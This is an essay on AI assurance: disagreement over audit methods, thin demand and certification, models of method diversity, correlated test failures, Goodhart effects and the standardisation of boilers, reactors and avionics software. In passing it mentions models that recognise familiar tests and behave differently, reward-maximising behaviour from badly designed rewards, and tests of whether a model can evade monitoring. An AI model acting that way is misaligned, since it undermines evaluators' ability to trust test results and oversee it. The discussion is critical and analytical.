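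In a later study, *Going pro*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 auditors, model evaluators, standards experts and training providers on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should help establish whether AI systems and the organisations behind them deserve trust, but they described the work itself so differently that the researchers found no coherent set of activities. Some with a background in finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for an examination with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as convenient shorthand with clients.

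The interviewees agreed most on the need for consensus standards. With shared criteria, auditors would know what to look for, and customers could much more easily see which of two systems did better. The interviewees were far less happy with existing standards. One auditor complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, by doing either very little or an enormous amount, and that one could "build a Walmart between the two". Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate after doing very different amounts of work.

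New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, all using the same metric. This metric, the impact ratio, divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The results are comparable, but several interviewees thought the audits missed too much because the ratio ignores accuracy. A tool that shortlisted 30% of men and 30% of women at random would get a perfect score. Groves and colleagues found that some practitioners saw an imperfect standard as a step forward, while others feared that even brief use of one would turn assurance into a formality.

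*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply the missing common framework. An outside assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people affected, and grades each stage of the project from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", with separate grades for how the team worked and what it produced. The researchers tried the framework on a large firm's tool for tagging business documents, interviewing four employees, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven people. They also presented it to six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit.

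Both groups described existing governance as internal and ad hoc. When the researchers asked about comparable frameworks, most of the experts named proprietary ones, either in-house governance standards or software that supports internal checks. Outsiders can't compare companies that each follow a private standard. Applying the framework also revealed problems. The firm had started the tagging tool largely to show that it was doing something with AI, and never deployed it.

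The results are encouraging, but the trial was small. The researchers applied their own framework, collected no data on how well either system performed, and recruited experts partly through their own contacts. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, sponsors the university centre that helped to fund the work. Some of the experts expected different assessors to reach different judgements. If so, two systems could receive different grades under the same framework only because different people assessed them. Nobody has yet measured how often that would happen.

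Work can also be duplicated when methods aren't comparable. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations would cut companies' costs and make it easier to operate across borders. This is likely, though the post doesn't estimate the saving. The post also calls for balancing standardisation with customisation for different languages, cultures and uses.

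That request is the main reply to the argument from comparability. CDEI's participants thought the right technique depended on the sector, the use and the level of risk, and one of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that methods for evaluating autonomous agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. The reply is sound, but it is only an argument against using one method for all of AI. A hospital has to compare triage models with each other, not with hiring tools, so differences between sectors don't justify measuring under-triage in four different ways.

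### Does disagreement keep the market small?

If buyers can't tell careful assurance from careless assurance, they have no reason to pay more for the careful kind. Careful providers then lose business to cheap ones, and buyers come to expect little from any provider. Economists call this a market for lemons. On this account, disagreement over methods would explain why few organisations buy independent assurance.

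Demand for assurance does seem to be weak. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust* reports on a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI and the UK's National Physical Laboratory held at an AI standards summit in Glasgow. In it, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in assurance, though Pratt does not say how many people answered the question. The summit drew assurance experts, researchers, policymakers and practitioners, some of whom would gain from higher demand, so the figure reflects concerns within the field rather than buyers' behaviour.

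The post attributes low demand to unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness of what independent assurance can offer, fear of exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks. It hardly mentions methods. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), reached similar conclusions with far more evidence, including a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews and focus groups with 35 members of the public. It attributes weak demand mainly to customers' poor understanding of AI's risks, the rules and the value of assurance. Only 35% of businesses had heard of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, so experts' disagreements about that technique did not put off the rest.

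Disagreement does play some part. In the same survey, 31% of respondents blamed a lack of internationally standard terms for their difficulty with the language of assurance. DSIT also found that the UK had no system for checking whether assurance products work. The market still grew. The department counted 84 specialist assurance firms, up from 17 in a government study the year before, although some of that increase may come from differences in how the two studies counted.

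CDEI's earlier survey allows a rough check of the lemons theory. If missing standards suppressed demand, the sectors that complained most about missing standards should also have complained most about a lack of demand. The automated vehicle sector fits this pattern, since it rated both a high priority. But finance rated the lack of standards a high priority and the lack of demand only a medium one, and recruitment rated the lack of demand high without listing missing standards at all. These results don't support the lemons theory, though they are weak evidence because the survey had only 41 respondents, and especially few from recruitment.

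Companies may also not want outsiders to examine their systems. A lawyer at a car company told Kim and colleagues that they could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Agreement on methods would not make companies submit to it, but a legal requirement would. One auditor in the Ada Lovelace study therefore wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027. Another interviewee warned that strict rules can let a few large firms dominate the market, and thought the EU's Digital Services Act had already done this for audits of online platforms.

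The market also lacks a trusted mark of competence. A hospital can check that its accountant is qualified, but has no equivalent check for an AI auditor. In *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, a practitioner says there is no university course for the work and describes learning it from product demonstrations and LinkedIn. DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK in 2024, though work on one has since begun. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for IT, now leads on professional standards within a national consortium.

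The lack of agreement harms certification more directly, because an examiner cannot test whether candidates do the job well until people agree on what the job is. Nearly all of Groves and colleagues' interviewees favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about who should run it, and many proposed their own organisation. Certificates already exist, but one interviewee said that some "just look nice" while others show real ability, with no easy way to tell which is which. Experienced practitioners may not bother to get one, so holding a certificate could become a sign of inexperience.

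A mark could also reassure people too much. Groves and colleagues cite a UK poll in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already need certification before they go on sale. Participants in DSIT's focus groups looked for shortcuts such as brand names and quality marks when deciding whether to trust a product. People who rely on a mark this way are unlikely to ask whether anyone has validated the method behind it.

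## When does a diversity of methods help?

Disagreement over methods may still do more good than harm. Its defenders make two claims that are easy to confuse. The exploration claim is that a field that tries many methods is less likely to settle on a poor one, which is a reason to put off choosing. The cross-checking claim is that methods that fail in different ways catch problems the others miss, which is a reason to keep several even after the field knows which is best.

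### Why researchers should not all back the favourite

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed the "division of cognitive labour". He argued that a research community can do better if its members spread out over several approaches, even when they all agree on which looks most promising, because each extra team on the favourite adds less than the one before.

Suppose five teams want to develop a reliable test for missed emergencies. There are two approaches, A and B, and only one can work. Everyone agrees there is a 70% chance that it is A and a 30% chance that it is B. Each team that pursues the workable approach has an independent 50% chance of success.

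| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 68% |
| 4 | 1 | 81% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% |
| 2 | 3 | 79% |

The fifth team on A adds only 2 percentage points to the chance of success, but on B it would add 15. If each team simply backs the approach more likely to succeed, all five will still choose A. Kitcher saw ambition as the remedy. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, summarises the conclusion that scientists who want fame may produce more successful science than those who only want the truth. In the example, five teams on A would each have a 13.6% chance of getting the credit, while a team alone on B would have 15%, so one team moves. The four teams still on A then have a 16% chance each, and a second team on B would have only 11%, so no one else moves. Together, the five selfish teams have an 81% chance of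 success, close to the best possible 84%.

In other models, cited by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) in *A narrowing of AI research?*, researchers crowd into the dominant technology because whoever maintains an alternative bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Their own analysis of AI papers suggests that the diversity of topics had stagnated, and that research involving companies tended to be narrower and more influential than academic research.

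AI assurance has many methods, but a field can accumulate methods without exploring them well. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes how this happened in metric learning, a branch of machine learning. Researchers had incentives to publish new methods but little reason to tune the older ones they used for comparison. The methods appeared to improve for more than a decade, but later researchers found very little improvement once they allowed for the growth in computing power. The same could easily happen with safety tests, since inventing a test probably brings more credit than checking someone else's.

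### When everyone sees the same results

Kitcher's teams know the odds from the start. In 2010 another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, modelled researchers who have to learn them from experience:

1. A small group of researchers can use either of two methods. Both succeed about half the time, and the better one is ahead by only a tenth of a percentage point.
2. Each researcher starts with a random opinion of each method, made up of two numbers between 0 and 4: α, which stands for past successes, and β, which stands for past failures. The researcher's estimate of the success rate is α / (α + β).
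3. In each round, every researcher picks the method with the higher estimate, uses it 1,000 times and counts the successes.
4. Researchers look at their own results and their neighbours', and add the new successes to α and the new failures to β.
5. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether the whole group had settled on the better method.

He compared groups with different patterns of communication. In a circle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. In a wheel, one researcher at the centre also exchanges results with everyone else. In a complete network, every researcher sees everyone's results. The circle settled on the better method most often and the complete network least often, so the groups that shared more information made more mistakes.

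This happens because a method produces evidence only while somebody is using it. Suppose a researcher rates one method at 25% when it succeeds 80% of the time, and correctly rates another at 75%. They will keep using the second method and never discover the mistake. In a complete network, an unlucky run for the better method can lead everyone to underrate it and abandon it at once. In a circle, only the neighbours see the unlucky run, and researchers further away keep using the better method until its results improve.

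*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes the long medical dispute over whether stomach acid or bacteria cause peptic ulcers. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria. The study was large and careful enough to persuade nearly everyone, and research on the bacterial theory almost stopped. But it had used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly. A few people persisted, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the bacterium was there and that it caused ulcers.

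Zollman found that stubbornness could protect a group as well as limited access to results could. When he let α and β start in the thousands, so that researchers needed far more evidence to change their minds, the complete network did best. But stubborn researchers who also saw few results often failed to agree within the 10,000 rounds. Zollman therefore recommended transient diversity, which lasts long enough for researchers to identify the better method and then ends.

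### How often does the effect occur?

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran an earlier version of the model with a much wider range of settings, and the 2010 version with some of those settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). They found that the advantage of sharing less was fragile. With ten researchers, it fell below 2 percentage points when the better method was ahead by one point, and they could not detect it when the lead reached 2.5 points. With 100 researchers and Zollman's tiny original lead, the circle was right 100% of the time and the complete network 99.12%. However, the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the complete network.

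The effect was largest when learning was hard, with few researchers, small samples and methods of nearly equal quality. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it odd to hide good data when the problem is a shortage of it. A community can get the same protection if some researchers keep testing the less popular method, or if everyone demands more data before dropping a method. They also mention a model in which some participants only want to persuade others of their view. Better-connected communities did better in that model, which is closer to AI assurance, where companies test products they hope to sell.

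Rosenstock and colleagues did find that some temporary diversity of belief was necessary in all the models they discussed. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, used a different kind of model and found that diversity helped only when the problem was difficult enough. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that the mechanisms that maintain diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

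Learning looks hard in AI assurance because there are only a handful of public institutes and a test may contain only 50 tasks. A more basic problem is that assurance lacks the regular feedback that all of these models assume. Zollman's researchers find out after every trial whether the method succeeded. A hospital that tests a triage model and approves it learns that the test was wrong only if patients come to harm and somebody traces the harm to the model. A hundred hospitals could use a hundred different tests for years and learn very little about which is best. Exploration only works if someone also checks the tests, for example by planting faults in a model and counting how many each test finds.

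### Kuhn and Feyerabend

Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that a field has to converge on a shared framework before it can make steady progress. In an immature science, rival schools start from different assumptions and favour different facts, so researchers keep defending their foundations and their results do not add up to much. Once the field accepts a shared framework, researchers can take the basics for granted and do detailed work, which eventually also shows where the framework fails.

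Paul Feyerabend argued in the 1960s that scientists should keep developing alternatives even to a well-supported theory, a policy he called proliferation. Scientists can find some of a theory's faults only if they have a rival theory, because without it they would not know where to look. He saw this plurality as a permanent part of science, though he did not want scientists to hold on to inferior theories forever.

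Safety assurance offers some support for Feyerabend. Klein and colleagues' three measures of complexity shared a flaw that comparing them with each other could not have revealed. The researchers found it only when they asked which explanations a person could read. Kuhn's complaint also fits, however. The four studies of triage tools on real patients were hard to combine because each had measured something different.

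Kuhn's and Feyerabend's views conflict less when applied to assurance than when applied to physics. Kuhn argues mainly for shared definitions and problems, which let results accumulate, while Feyerabend argues for rival ways of working on those problems. Engineers could agree on what counts as an under-triaged patient and still use competing tests to look for one. Kuhn himself thought some disagreement was necessary when a field chooses between theories. If every scientist applied the same rule to the same evidence, they would all switch theories at the same time, and nobody would have developed the new theory far enough to judge it.

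For a definition to be shared, people have to mean the same thing by the term. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and assume that they share a goal. The word "safe" could easily create this illusion in a hospital, where one person might use it to mean few missed emergencies and another to mean few delays.

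### Two tests that miss the same faults

Even a field that has identified its best method might want a second one as a check. In what Fishman and Hancox-Li call triangulation, researchers can be more confident in an answer if several methods lead to it, even when they are unsure which to trust. The added confidence is smaller if the methods are prone to the same errors.

Suppose each of two tests misses 10% of a model's faults. If the misses are independent, both tests miss the same fault 10% of 10% of the time, which is 1%. If the misses are correlated, the formula has an extra term:

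P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here p is the miss rate of each test and r is the correlation between their misses. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the probability that both tests miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Out of 1,000 faults, the two tests together miss 55, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. A hospital would do slightly better to spend its money on halving the first test's miss rate than on adding the second test, since the first test alone would then miss 50.

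Two tests can miss the same faults even if the teams that designed them never communicate, because the same faults may be hard for both tests to catch. Imagine that 800 of the 1,000 faults are easy and both tests always catch them, while each test has an even chance of missing any of the 200 hard ones. Each test still misses about 100 faults, or 10%. But even if chance alone decides which hard faults each test misses, about 50 faults will escape both tests, five times the 10 expected from multiplying the two miss rates.

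The correlation can also be slightly negative. If a team designs the second test to look for what the first one misses, the two together may miss nothing.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that the idea came from hardware, where spare components are valuable because parts generally wear out independently. Design mistakes may not occur independently.

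Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and the researchers ran every version on one million test cases. Jack Ganssle recounts on an engineering blog that many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Versions failed together more often than independence predicts, and the researchers rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

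The experiment covered one program, and supporters of N-version programming attacked the result. Knight and Leveson stress in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they examined only one aspect of the technique, the statistical independence of failures. Their experiment shows that engineers cannot calculate the benefit of using three versions by multiplying the versions' failure rates, but it does not show that three versions are no better than one.

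Engineers sometimes cannot measure whether safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that no experiment can justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high. If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 uses, an engineer who assumes independence will expect them to fail together once in 100 million. Confirming that would take hundreds of millions of trials. If a safety case multiplied the failure rates of several safeguards to reach the one-in-ten-million risk in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, nobody could check its assumption of independence. Independence is easy to check for two tests that each miss 10% of faults. A laboratory could plant 1,000 faults and see whether the number that both tests miss is closer to 10, which independence would predict, or to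 55.

N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Versions written by one language model may be even less independent than those written by 27 people. Safety tests also share weak points. Many use a language model as the judge, and 34 of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued run in a simplified sandbox. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in realistic settings, all 34 could miss it. Another such benchmark would help much less than inspecting the model's internals or monitoring it in use, which presumably have different blind spots.

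### Passing any test or passing them all

The value of a second test also depends on how people combine the results. Extra tests make it easier for an unsafe model to get through if the developer can choose whichever test it passes, but harder if it has to pass them all. Suppose again that each of ten independent tests passes 5% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones. An unsafe model has practically no chance of passing all ten, but a safe model has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰), so the hospital would turn away about 40% of safe models. If it required two tests instead, it would turn away just under 10% of safe models, and an unsafe model would pass one time in 400.

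Adding a poor method can therefore do harm. Tossing a coin as a second test would halve the number of unsafe models that pass, but it would also reject half of the safe ones. Fishman and Hancox-Li say that diversity is worth having only if the alternative methods meet a minimum standard of quality. The methods must suit the questions people want to ask, produce results in a reasonable time and at least do better than chance.

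Researchers disagree about how much diversity can make up for lower quality. Singer and Garzino Demo rely on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. Fishman and Hancox-Li accept the theorem but note that it depends on particular assumptions. They add that later work found experts can do substantially better than a diverse group of non-experts. For example, a hospital with one well-validated test should probably not replace it with five untried ones.

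### When a measure becomes a target

Diversity may also make tests harder to game. If every buyer looks at the same score, developers will optimise for it, and it may stop measuring what buyers care about (Goodhart's law). Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how researchers pursue top scores on popular benchmarks for money and reputation, although leaked questions and over-tuning make those scores a poor guide to real-world performance. Models can also recognise familiar tests and behave differently in them.

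Two of the largest AI companies recently argued over such a measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes perplexity as a common measure of AI models' capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it did not see in training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki reports the logarithm, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

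A shared number has advantages. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's figures to show that log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Outsiders could not have calculated this if OpenAI had kept the figures to itself.

Comparing companies is harder because, as Pachocki acknowledges, they train their models on different data and test them on different text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports the same objection from Microsoft's head of AI, and notes that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4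 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity because it reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not reflect the skills that models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as solving science problems and writing code.

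A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives more of Kaplan's argument. GPT-4.5 has a log-perplexity of 0.876 and OpenAI's o3 has 0.902, so a falling limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Yet o3 is more capable, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on the capability index Anthropic uses. Kaplan called perplexity easy to game and warned that a limit on it could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximise its score. He would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company.

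Perplexity measures capability, not safety, but the same thing could happen with a safety test. Suppose regulators' only requirement for triage models was an under-triage rate of at most 5%. A developer could meet it by rating almost everybody as urgent, which would overwhelm the department. No one would have cheated, and the measurement would be accurate, but regulators would need to measure over-triage as well to notice the problem.

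A regulator can counter other kinds of gaming without a second method. If a developer has trained its model on the test cases, the regulator can keep the method and use new, secret cases each year, as an exam board publishes the syllabus but not the questions. Gaming is therefore a stronger reason to use several methods when a measure leaves out something important than when the measure is sound and developers have merely seen the test cases.

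### What each benefit depends on

Exploration depends on people learning from each other's attempts. Suppose twenty hospitals each test triage models in their own way. They need a way to find out when a test was wrong, either by planting faults or by following up patients. They also have to share their failures as well as their successes, because a hospital that hears only of successes will overrate every method. Their tests can differ, but their reports have to be comparable. That requires the same definition of under-triage and the same cut-off for an urgent case, or at least enough raw data for somebody else to recalculate the results, as Alamoudi and colleagues did.

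Somebody also has to keep testing the less popular methods while the evidence is thin. A funder could pay for this, so that the field gets the benefit of Zollman's stubborn researchers without anyone having to ignore good data. The funder could state in advance how many planted faults a method has to find to keep its funding, so that the exploration doesn't go on indefinitely.

Cross-checking depends more on the tests themselves than on communication between hospitals. The two tests must look for the same fault, and the buyer must see both results, whatever they are. The tests must also fail on different cases, which a laboratory can check by running both on the same set of planted faults. If they miss the same ones, the hospital can drop the more expensive test and lose very little.

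## What happened when older engineering fields standardised early or late?

Once a field drops a test, it may struggle to bring it back, because laboratories stop training people to use it and nobody fixes its faults. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1980s, mostly for machines and consumer products. Their models explain how a field could get stuck with a poor choice, but historical evidence is needed to tell whether this actually happens. That evidence differs between steam boilers, nuclear reactors, aircraft software and encryption.

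### How a poor choice can stick

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful as more people adopt them. This can happen because users find faults and the next version is better, or because adopters benefit from compatibility. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway if its neighbours use the same one.

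A worked example from Arthur's later paper on the subject fits safety tests well. Suppose laboratories choose between tests A and B, one laboratory at a time, and each test improves with use:

| Laboratories already using the test | Value of A to the next laboratory | Value of B to the next laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first laboratory picks A, because 10 is more than 4. The second also picks A, because A has improved slightly and B has not. After 100 laboratories have done the same, the next one compares 20 with 4 and picks A again, although it would be getting 34 if everyone had used B. Each laboratory has chosen sensibly. A funder who preferred B could have paid the first laboratory a little over 6 to use it, and each of the next twenty or so a bit less. Persuading the 101st laboratory to use B, after 100 had chosen A, would take more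 than 16.

Arthur's main model adds chance. Half the adopters prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. They follow their own preferences until one technology gets so far ahead that its improvements outweigh preference, and from then on everyone chooses it. If the lead needed is four, the process is like tossing a coin until heads or tails is four ahead. That takes 16 tosses on average, so about 16 early adopters determine what everyone later chooses. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that the result may be inefficient, hard to predict and hard to change with ordinary taxes or subsidies. Lock-in is not certain, because the two technologies can share the market if both eventually stop improving.

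Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied what happens when a new standard arrives and users can only move to it gradually. The first to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everybody else, so a better standard may never be adopted. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. For example, the first hospital to adopt a new triage test would have no other hospital's results to compare with its own. The opposite problem, excess momentum, can occur because newcomers who choose the new standard ignore the users they leave stranded on the old one. If every new hospital adopted the new test, an older hospital with ten years of results from the previous test would lose its comparisons.

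Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that markets often get stuck like this. Anyone who could see the table above and expected more than 30 adopters would choose B. A company that owned B could also pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money later. They point to home video recorders, where Sony's Betamax had about two years' head start on VHS in America but lost its lead within months, mainly because VHS tapes ran for longer. They count a choice as a market failure only if people could have known it was bad at the time, not if it merely looks bad in hindsight.

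These objections are weaker for safety tests, which often have no owner who would profit from subsidising the first users. But nobody has the table, and if no one knows that B is better, choosing A may be unlucky without being a mistake. To judge the historical cases fairly, we therefore need to know whether people at the time could observe the harm, test the candidate methods against each other, and reverse the choice if it turned out badly.

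### Steam boilers: a code after a century of explosions

James Watt opposed high-pressure steam because he expected boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and boilers did explode. Nancy Leveson, in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), describes how engineers fitted safety valves to release excess pressure and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because nobody properly understood what happened inside a boiler. A standard requiring these devices in, say, 1820 would have made an inadequate remedy compulsory.

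The best figures concern steamboats on America's western rivers. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimated how far passengers and crew travelled each year and compared this with the number of explosions. Its rates imply 4 explosions and 30 deaths in 1825, and 10 explosions and 150 deaths in 1851. The public saw a worsening problem, but traffic had grown about 36-fold, so the number of explosions per mile travelled had fallen by more than 90%.

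Much of the improvement in steamboats came from craftsmen making small changes, such as a pump that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat stood at the dock. Langlois and colleagues think a dominant engine design helped. Steamboat builders had converged on one through practice by the end of the 1830s, without any law requiring it.

Experiments helped too, though slowly. Between 1831 and 1836, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test theories about boiler explosions, and blew up boilers in a quarry as part of the work. Its researchers disproved a popular theory that water in a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and people were still arguing about the causes of explosions more than ten years later. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000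 copies of a new report that included long extracts from the old one.

Congress meanwhile passed two safety laws. The law of 1838 required inspections but gave no criteria for them, and boat owners paid the inspectors. Langlois and colleagues could find no effect on explosions. The law of 1852 required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. Over the next eight years, the explosion rate averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. Their paper is a first draft, and one of its statistical tests contains an arithmetic error, but the corrected result still points to a change around 1852. The law also introduced licences for engineers, so the pressure test may not account for the whole drop. Even so, a duty to inspect had achieved little until Congress specified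 how to inspect and what counted as a pass.

The 1852 law did not cover factories. Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurer, counted 365 boiler explosions in the United States in 1897, or one a day. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. According to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), a manager at Hartford blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover". Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, after the American Society of Mechanical Engineers helped overcome manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference".

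The society, now known as ASME, began work on a wider code in 1911 at the suggestion of its president, who also ran a boiler company. The committee included manufacturers, users and government agencies. Their code, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was 114 pages long. By 2001 it had grown to more than 16,000 pages, and 49 of the 50 states had made parts of it law.

It is hard to say how many explosions the code prevented. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to it outstanding, but offers no comparison. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) notes that designers and operators had learned from accidents for decades, and they would presumably have kept learning without a code. It is easier to judge why the code took so long. Until the 1830s, engineers knew too little to write good rules. After 1852 they had a workable test, and ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*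 records that the society was already considering uniform boiler tests by 1885. Manufacturers' resistance and gaps in the law explain the last few decades of delay more than missing knowledge does.

### Power reactors: an early choice that may have been wrong

Most nuclear power stations use light water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan argued that this design became dominant mainly because of its early lead. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* supports this. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate. But the US Navy wanted reactors for submarines, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, favoured pressurised light water. The first nuclear submarine put to sea in 1955, and a light water power station opened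 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

General Electric and Westinghouse then extended the American lead in the mid-1960s by selling about a dozen light water plants at fixed prices, on which they lost heavily. This is the kind of subsidy that Liebowitz and Margolis expect a technology's owner to pay, but also the kind of temporary price cut that Farrell and Saloner warn can keep a rival out for good. The owner with the most money to spend need not have the best design. According to an account quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, the French sold the last gas-graphite plant to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered one.

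There are good reasons to doubt that this was a mistake. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor, in the submarine *Seawolf*, and found it less reliable. Britain and France spent 15 years promoting gas-graphite reactors, so the main rival had a long trial with government support. Britain's next gas-cooled design did no better at first. The Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. Canada's heavy water reactors also survived, so the lock-in was incomplete.

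Critics say light water reactors use fuel inefficiently and leave troublesome waste. The inefficiency mattered more when people expected uranium to run short than it did after more was discovered. Nobody has shown that another design would have produced cheaper or safer electricity with the same investment, and nobody could have known in the 1950s whether one would. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, the choice of light water reactors looks more like bad luck than a failure, and it may not have been a bad choice.

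Cowan's later model offers a reply that does not depend on knowing the better design. In it, each trial of a technology improves it and shows how good it is. Separate buyers tend to stop experimenting too early because most of the information benefits other people, whereas a central planner would pay for more trials. The researchers in Zollman's model abandon methods too soon for much the same reason. For reactors, though, each trial meant building a power station and waiting years for the results.

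Regulation has since made the choice harder to reverse. Nuclear Engineering International observes that licensing rules developed alongside light water reactors, and that detailed rules like those of the US regulator put other designs at a disadvantage. The same could easily happen to assurance methods. If a regulator designs its forms around SHAP rankings, a developer with a better kind of explanation has nowhere to enter it.

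### Safety-critical software: standards without proof that they work

Software standards mostly govern the work of assurance itself, rather than a product such as a boiler or reactor. The aviation industry published its first guidance on certifying software, DO-178, in 1982 and a major revision, DO-178B, in 1992. DO-178B sorts software by how bad a failure would be, from level A (a possible crash) to level E (no effect on safety), and requires more evidence for the more serious levels.

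At level A, for example, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program deploys a brake if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot pulls a lever or an automatic mode is on. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition matters. The rule is precise enough that two laboratories applying it to the same code should largely agree, but their agreement doesn't show whether the rule makes aircraft safer.

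IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, appeared between 1998 and 2000. It defines four safety integrity levels. At the highest, a system in continuous use should have less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Engineers cannot test software for that long, so the standard also recommends techniques for each level. A team can use every recommended technique and still not know whether its software meets the target.

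In a 2001 paper, *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, objected that most standards prescribe how to develop software and offer little direct evidence that the result is safe. Around that time, British analysts examined software for the C-130J transport aircraft that its developers had already produced to the DO-178B standard. They reported no discernible difference in the rate of flaws between level A and level B code. The analysis covered only one aircraft, and many of the flaws had no bearing on safety, but the extra work at level A should have made some difference.

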